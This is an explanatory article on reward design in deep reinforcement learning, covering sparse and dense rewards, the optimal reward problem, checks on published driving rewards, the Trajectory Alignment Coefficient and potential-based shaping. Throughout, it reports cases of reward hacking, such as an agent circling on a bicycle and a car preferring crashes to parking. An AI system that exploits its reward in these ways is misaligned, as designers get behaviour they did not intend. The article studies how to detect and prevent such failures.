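# Reward design in deep reinforcement learning: fast learning and faithful behaviour

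## What a reward function has to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error, without being shown the right moves. After the agent acts, its surroundings change and it receives a number, the reward, that scores what just happened. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the adjustable part is a neural network, which can handle inputs as large as the raw pixels of a video game. The method helped produce the first program to beat the best human players at Go, and engineers have since used it to fly stratospheric balloons, control robots and train language models.

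A reward function is the rule that turns events into rewards, and somebody has to supply it. Roy points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the designer only needs to know how to rate an attempt at the task, not how to solve it, so the agent can end up better than anyone who might have taught it. Most published research reports results on benchmarks that come with a reward function, but anyone with a new application has to write one. Qian, Weng and Tan (2023) distinguish two roles for the function in *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It guides the agent during training and defines what counts as correct behaviour, and it can do one well and the other badly.

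### How an agent improves

At each time step the environment is in some state, for instance the position of every piece on a chessboard. The agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the reward function issues a reward. The rule by which the agent chooses is its policy; in deep reinforcement learning this is a network that takes in the state and puts out a probability for each possible action. One run from start to finish, such as a single game, is an episode. The agent's aim is to make the return of an episode as large as possible on average:

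$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. A common rule of thumb is that the agent's effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 100 steps in this case.

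The value function gives the average return an agent will get from a given state if it follows a given policy. Value depends on the policy as well as the state. For example, the same chess position is worth more to a strong player than to a beginner.

REINFORCE, one of the oldest algorithms for improving a policy network, learns directly from sampled episodes. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy, which is partly random, so the episodes differ. The algorithm computes each episode's return and adjusts the network's weights to make the episode's actions more probable in proportion to that return. The agent then plays another batch with the new weights. A single episode is poor evidence, because a blunder in a game the agent won gets credit along with the good moves, and only averaging over many episodes distinguishes them. Two refinements reduce the noise. The algorithm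 can credit each action with only the rewards that came after it, and it can subtract the value function's estimate from the return, so that an action becomes more probable only when the return was higher than expected.

The designer's wishes enter this procedure only through the numbers $r_t$.

### Sparse and dense rewards

Suppose a task consists of 20 choices in a row between two actions, and succeeds only if all 20 are correct. The natural reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else. This is a sparse reward, one that arrives only at rare events. An untrained agent chooses more or less at random, so it succeeds about once in $2^{20}$ episodes, or about once in a million. Until the first success, every return is zero. REINFORCE multiplies each adjustment to the network by the return, so the network does not change and the agent learns nothing.

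A dense reward, by contrast, is given at most or all steps. If each correct choice earns a point, the random agent collects about ten points in its first episode and a few more or fewer in its second, so the algorithm can immediately start to favour the choices that earned points.

But the designer of a real task seldom knows which choices are correct, since if she did, she could program them. She can instead reward some plausible sign of progress. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gives the example of a chess program. A reward for winning is very sparse, so the designer might add one for capturing the opponent's queen. An agent can then score well by capturing queens in games that it loses. Sorg also describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They added a small bonus for travelling in the right direction but,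 at first, no penalty for travelling in the wrong one, so the agent rode in circles.

This is reward hacking, which means obtaining high reward through behaviour the designer did not intend. The agent is working correctly when this happens, as the circling bicycle was when it maximised its return as written. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that collects 0.1 at every step forever has a discounted return of $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$. That equals the return from reaching a goal worth 10 immediately, and exceeds the return from reaching it at any later time. A designer who compared only the two rewards, 0.1 and 10, would probably expect the agent to prefer the goal. According to Roy, repairs to a reward function are so hard to foresee because accumulation over time, discounting and competing reward terms interact in this way.

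A dense reward offers more to exploit because the agent can collect it in more states. Under a sparse reward for success, a policy must bring about the success event to score at all. When the agent is instead rewarded at every step for a sign of progress, it can exploit any state where that sign doesn't match actual progress. An agent that explores millions of states will find many such states that the designer never pictured.

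However, a sparse reward is faithful only to the event that triggers it. Sorg imagines a designer who rewards a self-driving car for reaching its destination and punishes it for crashing. The car then drives on the shoulder because nothing in its reward penalises that. Calling sparse rewards faithful therefore assumes that the rewarded event captures everything that matters, which is nearly true of winning at chess but far from true of driving.

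### Two budgets

Learning can require both environment steps, which are the actions the agent takes in the real or simulated world, and human labels, which are the judgements or demonstrations that people provide. Researchers call a method sample-efficient when it needs few steps or labels to reach a given performance, but a method can reduce one by using more of the other.

In the 20-choice task, human labels can replace most of the environment steps. With the sparse reward, the agent needs about a million episodes of 20 steps, or some 21 million environment steps, before its first success. It needs no human labels, since a few lines of code can check for success. If a person instead marked each choice right or wrong, an agent that remembered the marks would know the whole sequence after one episode, using 20 environment steps and 20 labels, because with only two actions a mark of "wrong"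 also reveals the right one. A neural network would need far more of both, and real tasks are not fixed sequences, but labels still reduce the number of environment steps needed.

Behavioural cloning is at one extreme. It drops the reward and trains the policy to reproduce the actions in a set of demonstrations. Training uses no environment steps, but people have to provide the demonstrations. A well-known weakness is that small errors carry the agent into states the demonstrations never covered, where it makes larger ones. Qian and colleagues work at the other extreme. They assume that the designer already has a formula that scores overall performance, such as the power efficiency of a data centre, and their method learns a step-by-step reward from that formula while it trains the policy. The method needs no human labels and relies entirely on interaction with the environment. They report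 that applying a REINFORCE-like algorithm directly to the formula used too many samples and performed worse. Reward models, which are networks that learn from people's judgements to predict reward, fall between these extremes.

Which of these matters more depends on the setting. Steps in a fast simulator take little time, while steps on a physical robot are slow and wear out its parts. Figures for a single training run also understate the total training needed, because designers usually find a reward function by trial and error. Roy notes that each new draft requires training an agent to convergence before anyone can see its effect. A task that takes ten drafts therefore needs ten full training runs.

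### When the reward should differ from the goal

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) argued in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that a gap between the reward and the designer's goal can be an advantage. In their evolutionary setting, a fitness function scores an agent's whole history, while the agent learns from a separate reward function. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness, and it need not resemble the fitness function.

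Singh and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for each time step on which the agent was not hungry, and water added nothing. But a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at every step. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty, so it penalised thirst, which the fitness function ignored. Every reward function that beat the best one built from fitness alone had a penalty of this kind. The penalty helped only within a narrow range and worked best when the two rewards differed by 0.04. Some reward functions made not being thirsty so rewarding that the agents kept drinking and ate too little.

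Sorg restated the idea for a designer instead of evolution, and called it the optimal reward problem:

$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, U_O(h) \;\middle|\; h \sim M\langle A(R)\rangle \,\right]$$

The designer has a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions. She gives each candidate $R$ to the agent $A$, lets the agent learn and act in the environment $M$, and records the history $h$. She scores that history with $U_O$, the return under her own objective, and keeps the candidate with the best average score. The agent never receives $U_O$ unless it is the winning candidate. If the designer's own objective is in the set, the winner does at least as well as that objective.

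Sorg's main example shows how much the best reward for an agent can differ from the designer's objective. On another 6-by-6 grid, worms lie in one corner and fish in another. The designer's objective gives 0.04 for eating a worm and 1.0 for eating a fish, but to get a fish the agent must carry a worm past several barriers without eating it. The agent used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Sorg searched for the best reward at 50 different time limits, from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For limits between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent had time to learn to fish but not enough to benefit from it, and the best reward heavily penalised eating fish, reversing the designer's ranking. From 26,000 steps on, the signs flipped, and the best reward was high for fish and strongly negative for worms,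 so that the agent would not eat the worms it needed as bait.

To make a fair comparison, Sorg also trained agents on the objective itself, adding to all their rewards the constant that worked best at each time limit. Those agents fished only when the limit was about 40,000 steps or more, and even then they stayed roughly 450 points behind.

The benefit comes from the agent's limits. In a second experiment, Sorg used agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead in a small maze, where they sometimes had to look eight steps ahead to see food. An extra reward for actions the agent had not tried recently helped agents with a shorter look-ahead, because it made them search systematically instead of wandering. It did not help agents that looked eight or more steps ahead. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, reports this experiment and makes the general claim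 that a designed reward can reduce the effect of an agent's limits. A limited agent may never reach the best policy, and Sorg's rewards are meant to change the policy it settles on. This differs from potential-based shaping, which adds a reward whose form leaves the best policy unchanged.

Fidelity is how closely the trained behaviour, rather than the reward function, matches what the designer intended. A reward function that closely resembles the goal can produce a worse agent than one that contradicts it. A reward fitted to a learner's limits can also go wrong when those limits change. The reward that Sorg found for 25,000 steps keeps an agent eating worms however long it runs, and by step 26,000 an agent with the fishing reward has overtaken it.

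The approach has obvious practical gaps. The experiments used tiny worlds and agents that stored their estimates in a table. Each search worked by brute force through a list of candidate rewards, simulating separate lifetimes for each one. Few people would have enough computing power to do that with a large neural network. More seriously, the designer must be able to write down $U_O$. Sorg assumes that the designer understands her own preferences, and explicitly sets aside the case where she discovers what she wanted only when she sees the car on the shoulder. If $U_O$ leaves out something she cares about, the search will still choose the reward that best serves that incomplete objective.

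Roy's thesis starts from the same two demands, that a reward function must let the agent learn efficiently and must lead to behaviour that matches the designer's intentions. Roy calls these aims "often conflictual" and adds that the difficulty seems to grow as the algorithms become more capable. The evidence is a list of published cases in which agents exploited their rewards. These cases show that the conflict occurs, but not how often or whether better methods avoid it. Answering those questions requires three figures for each method: the environment steps it used, the human labels it used, and the score of the resulting behaviour on a task measure, which is an assessment of the intended behaviour that the designer keeps out of training.

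The fishing experiment counts against the strongest reading of the claim, because a single change of reward made the agent both learn sooner and do better by the designer's own standard. Sorg could show this because the standard was a sum over worms and fish, but most of the tasks people now want agents to do have no such sum.

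## Testing a candidate reward against the intended behaviour before training

A designer who has no formula for good behaviour can usually still say which of two attempts was better, which is enough to test a candidate reward function before training. She ranks a few trajectories (records of the states and actions in an episode) from best to worst, then checks whether their returns under the candidate reward put them in the same order. Calculating the returns takes minutes, whereas testing the reward on an agent takes a full training run.

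### The procedure

The designer first lists the outcomes that matter. For a self-driving car, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress to the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. Any outcome she leaves out of the reward has no effect on the return, so a reward for progress alone permits violent acceleration.

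Each outcome also needs a definition, and an obvious definition can fail. Suppose a designer measures progress as the fraction of the route completed. One car always stops halfway, while another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both average 50% progress, but Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second for commuting.

Next, the designer chooses a task measure. Existing measures tend to be narrow. California, for example, requires companies to report how many miles their cars drive per disengagement, which is when the car's autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Safety drivers who take over early lower that figure but prevent collisions, so miles per disengagement and miles per collision are more informative together than separately.

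To test a candidate reward, the designer collects different kinds of trajectories: a success, a failure, an episode in which the agent does nothing, and any exploit she can think of, such as driving in circles. They can come from human demonstrations or partly trained agents, or she can describe them on paper. She ranks them, preferably before seeing any returns, and computes each one's return under the candidate reward. If she ranks one trajectory above another but the candidate gives it a lower return, the candidate has a flaw. The test uses no environment steps when the trajectories already exist, and the only human labels it needs are the rankings.

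### Published rewards for driving

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to the authors. They applied eight checks.

| Check | What the designer asks | Result in the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a style of driving instead of an outcome? | 8 of 10 failed |
| Preference order | Does a clearly worse trajectory get a higher return? | 7 of 9 failed |
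| Risk tolerance | At what crash risk does driving still beat staying parked? | 9 of 9 were too lenient |
| Loopholes | Does a trained agent behave badly in a way that the reward pays for? | One mild case, none catastrophic |
| Missing outcomes | Does the reward omit something that matters? | No count |
| Redundant outcomes | Do two terms measure the same thing? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did the designers tune the reward to make agents perform better? | 8 of the 8 teams that described their process |
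| Incomplete description | Does the paper omit part of the reward, discount factor, time step or ending conditions? | 9 of 10 |

A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a problem, while Knox and colleagues treat failing any of the last four as a warning.

For the preference check, they compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway along its route with a car that never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone prefers the parked car. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten papers, because a collision was impossible in the tenth. Seven of those nine rewards gave the crash the higher return. By their account, the reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave one point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, the crashing car scores 501 and the parked car scores 0.

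These estimates depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the seven rewards came from a racing video game, where a crash matters less. Knox and colleagues also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers trained with it. Including it would probably not have made the rewards look better, because discounting shrinks a penalty at the end of a drive more than the points collected on the way.

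The shaping failures came from rewards for staying in the centre of the lane, overtaking or not changing lanes. These behaviours usually accompany good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also penalises a car that moves away from an erratic pedestrian. None of the eight papers separated such terms from the rewards for outcomes. Most also didn't report returns, so it is hard to tell whether bad driving came from poor learning or from the reward.

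### How much risk a reward allows

A reward can rank success above parking and parking above a crash, and still favour reckless driving. To find out, the designer compares the safe option with a gamble between the good and bad outcomes. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use an example in which arriving is worth +10, crashing −50 and staying parked 0. If the car crashes on a fraction $q$ of its trips, driving and parking have the same average return when

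$$10(1-q) - 50q = 0, \qquad q = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

With a reward of 10 for a completed trip and a penalty of 50 for a crash, driving has a higher average return than not driving whenever the crash risk is below one in six. The reward therefore favours driving even when the car crashes on one trip in seven, a risk nobody would accept.

The designer can also start from the crash risk she would accept and work out the penalty from it. If arriving is still worth 10, a break-even risk of one crash in 10,000 trips requires a penalty of 99,990. Knox and colleagues suggest pricing every outcome in money so that designers don't have to invent the weights. Some of these prices already exist, such as the $11.6 million at which the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life in 2020.

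Only two of the nine driving rewards had ranked the parked car above the crash, and both failed the risk check. One was for crossing an intersection. It subtracted 0.01 per time step and 10 for a collision, and added 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues estimated a return of 0.8 for a successful crossing, −1 for waiting until time ran out and −10.1 for crashing halfway. If $p$ is the probability of success, the break-even point is

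$$-1 = 0.8p - 10.1(1-p), \qquad p \approx 0.835$$

Driving earns as much reward as waiting if the car completes about five crossings per crash. Each crossing is only about 20 metres long, so this means a crash every 110 metres.

Under the stricter reward, a car that crashes once every 1.02 kilometres scores the same as a parked car. That is about 2,000 times the collision rate that Knox and colleagues roughly estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

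### What trial and error does to a reward

Those eight teams all followed much the same routine of writing a reward as a weighted sum, training an agent, watching it, and adjusting the weights or terms, which they repeated until the agent drove acceptably. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then observed 30 people designing rewards this way.

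The participants came from four American research universities, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings for a version of Singh's grid, where an agent must drink before it can eat. A reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Task performance was the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent was not hungry.

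Booth and colleagues tested rewards that experts had written for a simple task in a world of at most 36 squares. They computed the best policy for each reward and checked whether it did as well on the task measure as the best possible policy. Of the rewards, 83% passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners.

The usual cause was grading the states one at a time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Although each number sounds reasonable by itself, the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and keep drinking without ever eating, which earns 0.3 at almost every step. Of the experts, 83% reasoned about single states in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Comparing the return of an agent that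 only drinks with that of one that also eats would have exposed the mistake before training.

Booth and colleagues also asked whether the experts had overfitted their rewards, that is, tuned them to work with one algorithm at the expense of others. They trained new agents on every reward that a participant had tried, using standard versions of three deep reinforcement learning algorithms (DDQN, PPO and A2C). They recorded overfitting if a discarded reward clearly beat the final choice with at least one of the three. Of the 22 participants to whom the test applied, 15 (68%) met this criterion. One participant discarded a reward with which DDQN scored about 138,000 on the task measure over all of training, and submitted one with which it scored about 1,000. The criterion is loose, because it also includes people who simply picked the worse of their own rewards.

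The computer experiments in the same paper are better evidence of overfitting. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the task measure during training. Then they changed only the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. Kendall's tau between the rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. For 107 rewards that participants had written, all correct in the easier layouts, tau between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With ten runs per setting, noise must account for some of the disagreement, but 30 further runs of one reward confirmed a large gap between DDQN and A2C.

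A reward that speeds up learning with one algorithm may therefore not help another, and it may be unnecessary. Almost all participants (97%) added rewards beyond the task measure, although every available algorithm could learn from the task measure alone. For PPO and A2C, the task measure was the best of the 107 rewards. Booth and colleagues recommend writing the reward function twice, once as a fixed definition of the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm, which can change when the algorithm does.

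### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Checking pairs by hand reveals flaws but doesn't show whether one imperfect candidate is better than another. Muslimani and colleagues turned the comparison into a score between −1 and 1, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, by applying Kendall's tau to a person's ranking and the reward's:

$$\sigma_{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and $Q$ the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that tie only for the person. The items can be single trajectories or gambles between them, in which case the average return decides the order. Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with the +10, −50 and 0 reward:

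| Item | Average return | Order by return | Person's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Arrives on 90% of trips, crashes on 10% | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four items make six pairs. The two rankings agree on five and disagree on one, the gamble against the parked car, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/\sqrt{6 \times 6} \approx 0.67$. If the reward gave 10 for arriving and 0 for everything else, parking and crashing would tie. Then $P=4$, $Q=1$ and $X_0=1$, and the coefficient would fall to $3/\sqrt{6 \times 5} \approx 0.55$.

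The coefficient depends heavily on which items are in the list. Doubling the crash penalty to 100 lowers the gamble's average return to −1 and raises the coefficient to a perfect 1, yet driving still earns a higher average return than parking at any crash risk below one in eleven. The designer can avoid this problem by including a gamble whose crash risk is just above the highest she would accept. The coefficient also gives every pair the same weight, so misranking a crash lowers it no more than misranking a slightly bumpy ride.

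Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change the coefficient. Potential-based shaping also leaves it unchanged if the items being compared start from the same distribution of states, because shaping then shifts all their average returns by the same amount. Muslimani and colleagues prove this for episodes of unlimited length.

They recommend taking trajectories from agents partly trained on a variety of rewards, so that their behaviour varies. This takes some environment steps, but the designer can reuse the trajectories for every candidate reward. In the food-and-water grid, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

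The study tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two reward functions for that grid. Everyone saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, which came from the task measure standing in for a human expert. Participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. Their average rating of the mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. The ranking contained no human error, though, and the study didn't count the time a real expert would need to produce one.

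In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must touch down on a pad. One of the researchers had compared pairs of video clips by eye. All eleven participants saw the returns their weights gave the clips, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, against 20% for the other five (p = 0.042). The standard error for the group of five was also 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one person's reward worked nearly always and the other four almost never did. With groups this small, a different result for one person could have changed the conclusion.

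Participants who saw the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues went on to let a computer do the adjusting. A learning algorithm can't maximise the coefficient directly, because a small change in the weights usually reverses no pairs and leaves the score where it was. Their replacement, Soft-TAC, is a smooth loss that a reward model can minimise:

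$$L = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\, y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2))\big) \right]$$

Here $G$ is the return that the reward model gives to a trajectory, and $y$ is 1 if the person preferred $\tau_1$ and −1 if she preferred $\tau_2$. Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and a larger $\alpha$ makes the loss closer to a simple count of pairs.

When the model's prediction strongly contradicts a label, the Soft-TAC curve is almost flat, so that label has little influence on training. This helps if the label is wrong. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for learning a reward from comparisons, still produces a large gradient for such pairs. Muslimani and colleagues prove that mislabelled pairs do not change which reward is best under Soft-TAC, as long as each label is more likely right than wrong. But the proof relies on $\alpha$ growing without limit, where the loss has no usable gradient,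 so the guarantee holds only approximately in practice.

The measured gains were mixed. In Lunar Lander, the success rate was 70% with Soft-TAC and 50% with cross-entropy, a difference that was not statistically significant, while training on the simulator's own reward gave 100%. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the two losses led to returns of 1,011 and 991, against 2,540 for agents trained on the true reward. The clearest gain came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the best laps averaged 271 seconds with Soft-TAC and 278 with cross-entropy. There, the labels came from recorded lap times rather than human judgement, and the method had to learn only one weight. A high coefficient on the comparisons used to fit a reward is not a test of that reward, so the designer needs fresh comparisons to test it.

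### Comparing a candidate with a trusted reward

Sometimes a trusted reward function already exists, for example on a benchmark where researchers want to know how well a learned reward recovers the original. They can then compare the two functions directly. Gleave and colleagues proposed the best-known measure, EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It first converts both rewards to a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping, and then computes how strongly they correlate across transitions, which are single steps from one state to the next. If $\rho$ is the correlation, the distance, as written in *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022), is

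$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Two rewards that differ only in scale and shaping have distance 0, and exact opposites have distance 1. Gleave and colleagues found that the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well agents trained on the learned reward would do, even in environments that weren't used to learn that reward.

An exact calculation needs every possible transition, which is feasible only in small environments (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, 2025). *STARC* (2023) also proves that all measures of EPIC's type are unsound, meaning that a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the range of possible returns. Two rewards can be close by such a measure and still lead to opposite behaviour. A more basic practical problem for a new task is that the comparison requires a trusted reward function, and a designer who had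 one would not need to test a candidate.

### What these tests miss

A ranking tests the reward only on the trajectories it includes. The designers of the bicycle reward would have caught their mistake by computing the return for riding in circles, but they would have had to think of that behaviour first. Trial and error has an advantage because a trained agent finds trajectories that nobody imagined. Knox and colleagues suspect that trial and error is why they saw no catastrophic loopholes in published driving rewards. They suggest that when an agent does something odd, the designer should edit the episode just enough to remove the odd behaviour, then compute the return for both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole, and the designer can add the pair to her ranking. Monitoring during training can catch other cases.

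The trajectories also have to come from varied environments, as the drop from 83% to 47% in Booth's study shows. Repairing a reward for one layout can break it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, had people write a separate reward for each environment. Their method assumes that each reward produces good behaviour in its own environment, and infers which common rewards are consistent with all of them. Compared with tuning one reward for every environment, this took 51.4% less time, and the shortfall from the best possible return on new environments was 69.8% smaller. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features.

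The coefficient assumes that the people ranking the behaviour have consistent preferences. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, every reward function must contradict at least one of those judgements, so the best possible score is 1/3. Muslimani and colleagues also warn that the coefficient will be misleading if people state preferences they don't hold. Even a consistent and sincere ranking can still leave out other people the agent affects, such as the pedestrians.

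A reward can pass all of these tests and still be useless for training. In the task with 20 choices, a reward of 1 for complete success exactly matches the preferences of a designer who considers all failures equally bad, but an untrained agent almost never earns it. Strict crash penalties can cause a similar problem, because an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn that staying parked is its best option, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or raising the crash penalty gradually to its true value as the driving improves. Ranking trajectories can't show whether such measures are necessary, because that also depends on the learning algorithm.

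## Adding extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

The bicycle agent in Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap, it earned a bonus while heading towards the goal and received no penalty while heading away.

A natural fix is to subtract as much reward when the agent moves away as it received for moving closer, so that a full lap gives no net reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out the general form of a fix that leaves the best policy unchanged in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.

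### The theorem

The designer first picks a potential, which is a number $\Phi(s)$ for each state $s$, usually a rough guess at how promising that state is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the task reward plus a shaping reward, the discounted change in potential:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Any policy that is optimal with the shaping reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

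To see why, add up the shaping rewards over an episode that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$. The second step, discounted once, contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and its last term cancels the first term of the step before. The same happens at every later step, so the sum collapses like a telescope and only two terms survive:

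$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the episode ends in a terminal state with a potential of zero, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ is zero. If the episode goes on forever, the term vanishes as $T$ grows, because $\gamma^T$ tends to zero and the potential is bounded. In both cases, the extra rewards change the return of every policy starting from $s_0$ by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

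Suppose a corridor has cells numbered 0 to 5. Entering cell 5 ends the episode and earns a reward of 10, and every other step earns 0. The agent is in cell 3, and $\gamma = 0.99$. If it takes two steps forward, it earns the 10 on the second step, for a return of $0.99 \times 10 = 9.90$. If it moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever, its return is 0.

A reward like the first bicycle reward would add 1 for every step forward and nothing for a step back. Finishing then earns $1 + 0.99 \times 11 = 11.89$. Moving back and forth forever earns 1 on every other step, for a total of $1/(1-0.99^2) = 50.25$, so the best policy is never to finish.

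If the potential is the cell number, with 0 for the terminal cell, the step from 3 to 4 earns $0.99 \times 4 - 3 = 0.96$ and the step back earns −1.03. Starting from cell 3, finishing gives a discounted return of $0.96 + 0.99 \times (10-4) = 6.90$, while shuttling between 3 and 4 forever gives −3, which is $-\Phi(3)$.

| Extra reward | Finishing | Shuttling | Finishing leads by |
|---|---|---|---|
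| None | 9.90 | 0 | 9.90 |
| +1 per step forward | 11.89 | 50.25 | −38.36 |
| Potential = cell number | 6.90 | −3.00 | 9.90 |
| Potential = minus the cell number | 12.90 | 3.00 | 9.90 |

The potential in the last row rewards moving away from the prize, and the theorem still applies to it. A step forward from cell 3 now earns −0.96 and a step back earns 1.02, so an agent that has not yet found the prize in cell 5 learns to head for cell 0. If training stops before the agent finds the prize, the designer is left with that behaviour. The theorem covers only the best policy, so it does not guarantee that an agent will learn a good policy in limited training or that shaping will speed up learning. Proofs of faster learning need further assumptions.

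The sum collapses for every policy, not only the best one. As Klassen (2016) notes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shaping therefore preserves near-optimal policies too. A policy that falls one point short of the best possible return with shaping also falls one point short without it.

For the same reason, shaping preserves every fault in the original reward. The CARLA driving reward that Knox and colleagues examined would still rank crashing above staying parked, whatever potential the designer added.

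Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of extra reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. A reward for staying in the centre of the lane, for instance, is added at every step and never taken back, so it is not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions that other forms can still be safe in particular environments, though none is safe in all of them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing, for each task, the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

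### Shaping as a head start

For Q-learning, shaping has a simple interpretation. After every step, the algorithm corrects its estimate of the return from the action just taken, which is called the action's Q-value:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that shaping has the same effect on such an agent as adding $\Phi(s)$ to its initial Q-values.

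Two agents in the corridor both learn with $\alpha = 0.5$. The first starts with every Q-value at 0 and receives the shaping reward. The second receives no shaping, but its Q-values start at the cell number. If both step from cell 3 to cell 4, the first agent's Q-value for going right rises from 0 to 0.48, and the second's rises from 3 to $3 + 0.5 \times (0.99 \times 4 - 3) = 3.48$. If both step from cell 3 to cell 2 instead, their Q-values for going left become −0.51 and 2.49. In cell 3, the second agent's values stay 3 higher for both actions, so the two agents always prefer the same action. Wiewiora's proof covers any rule for choosing actions that depends only on the differences between Q-values, which includes nearly all the common ones.

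The potential therefore acts as an initial value estimate that later experience overwrites. An agent with a table of Q-values doesn't need shaping, because the designer can initialise the table with the potential. Shaping remains useful in deep reinforcement learning because a neural network's initial outputs are difficult to set state by state. However, Bahrpeyma warns that the exact equivalence does not automatically hold for neural networks.

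A head start can also slow an agent down. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that the time an agent takes to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if its Q-values start below their true values. With optimistic initial values, the time grows only polynomially, at least where actions have predictable results.

Ng and colleagues suggested using the optimal value function as the potential. In the corridor, this function is 10 at cell 4, 9.90 at cell 3 and 9.80 at cell 2. A step from 3 to 4 then earns a shaping reward of 0 and a step from 3 to 2 earns −0.20, so the agent can identify the right move from the next reward alone. But a designer who knew the optimal value function would not need to train an agent, so in practice she has to approximate it.

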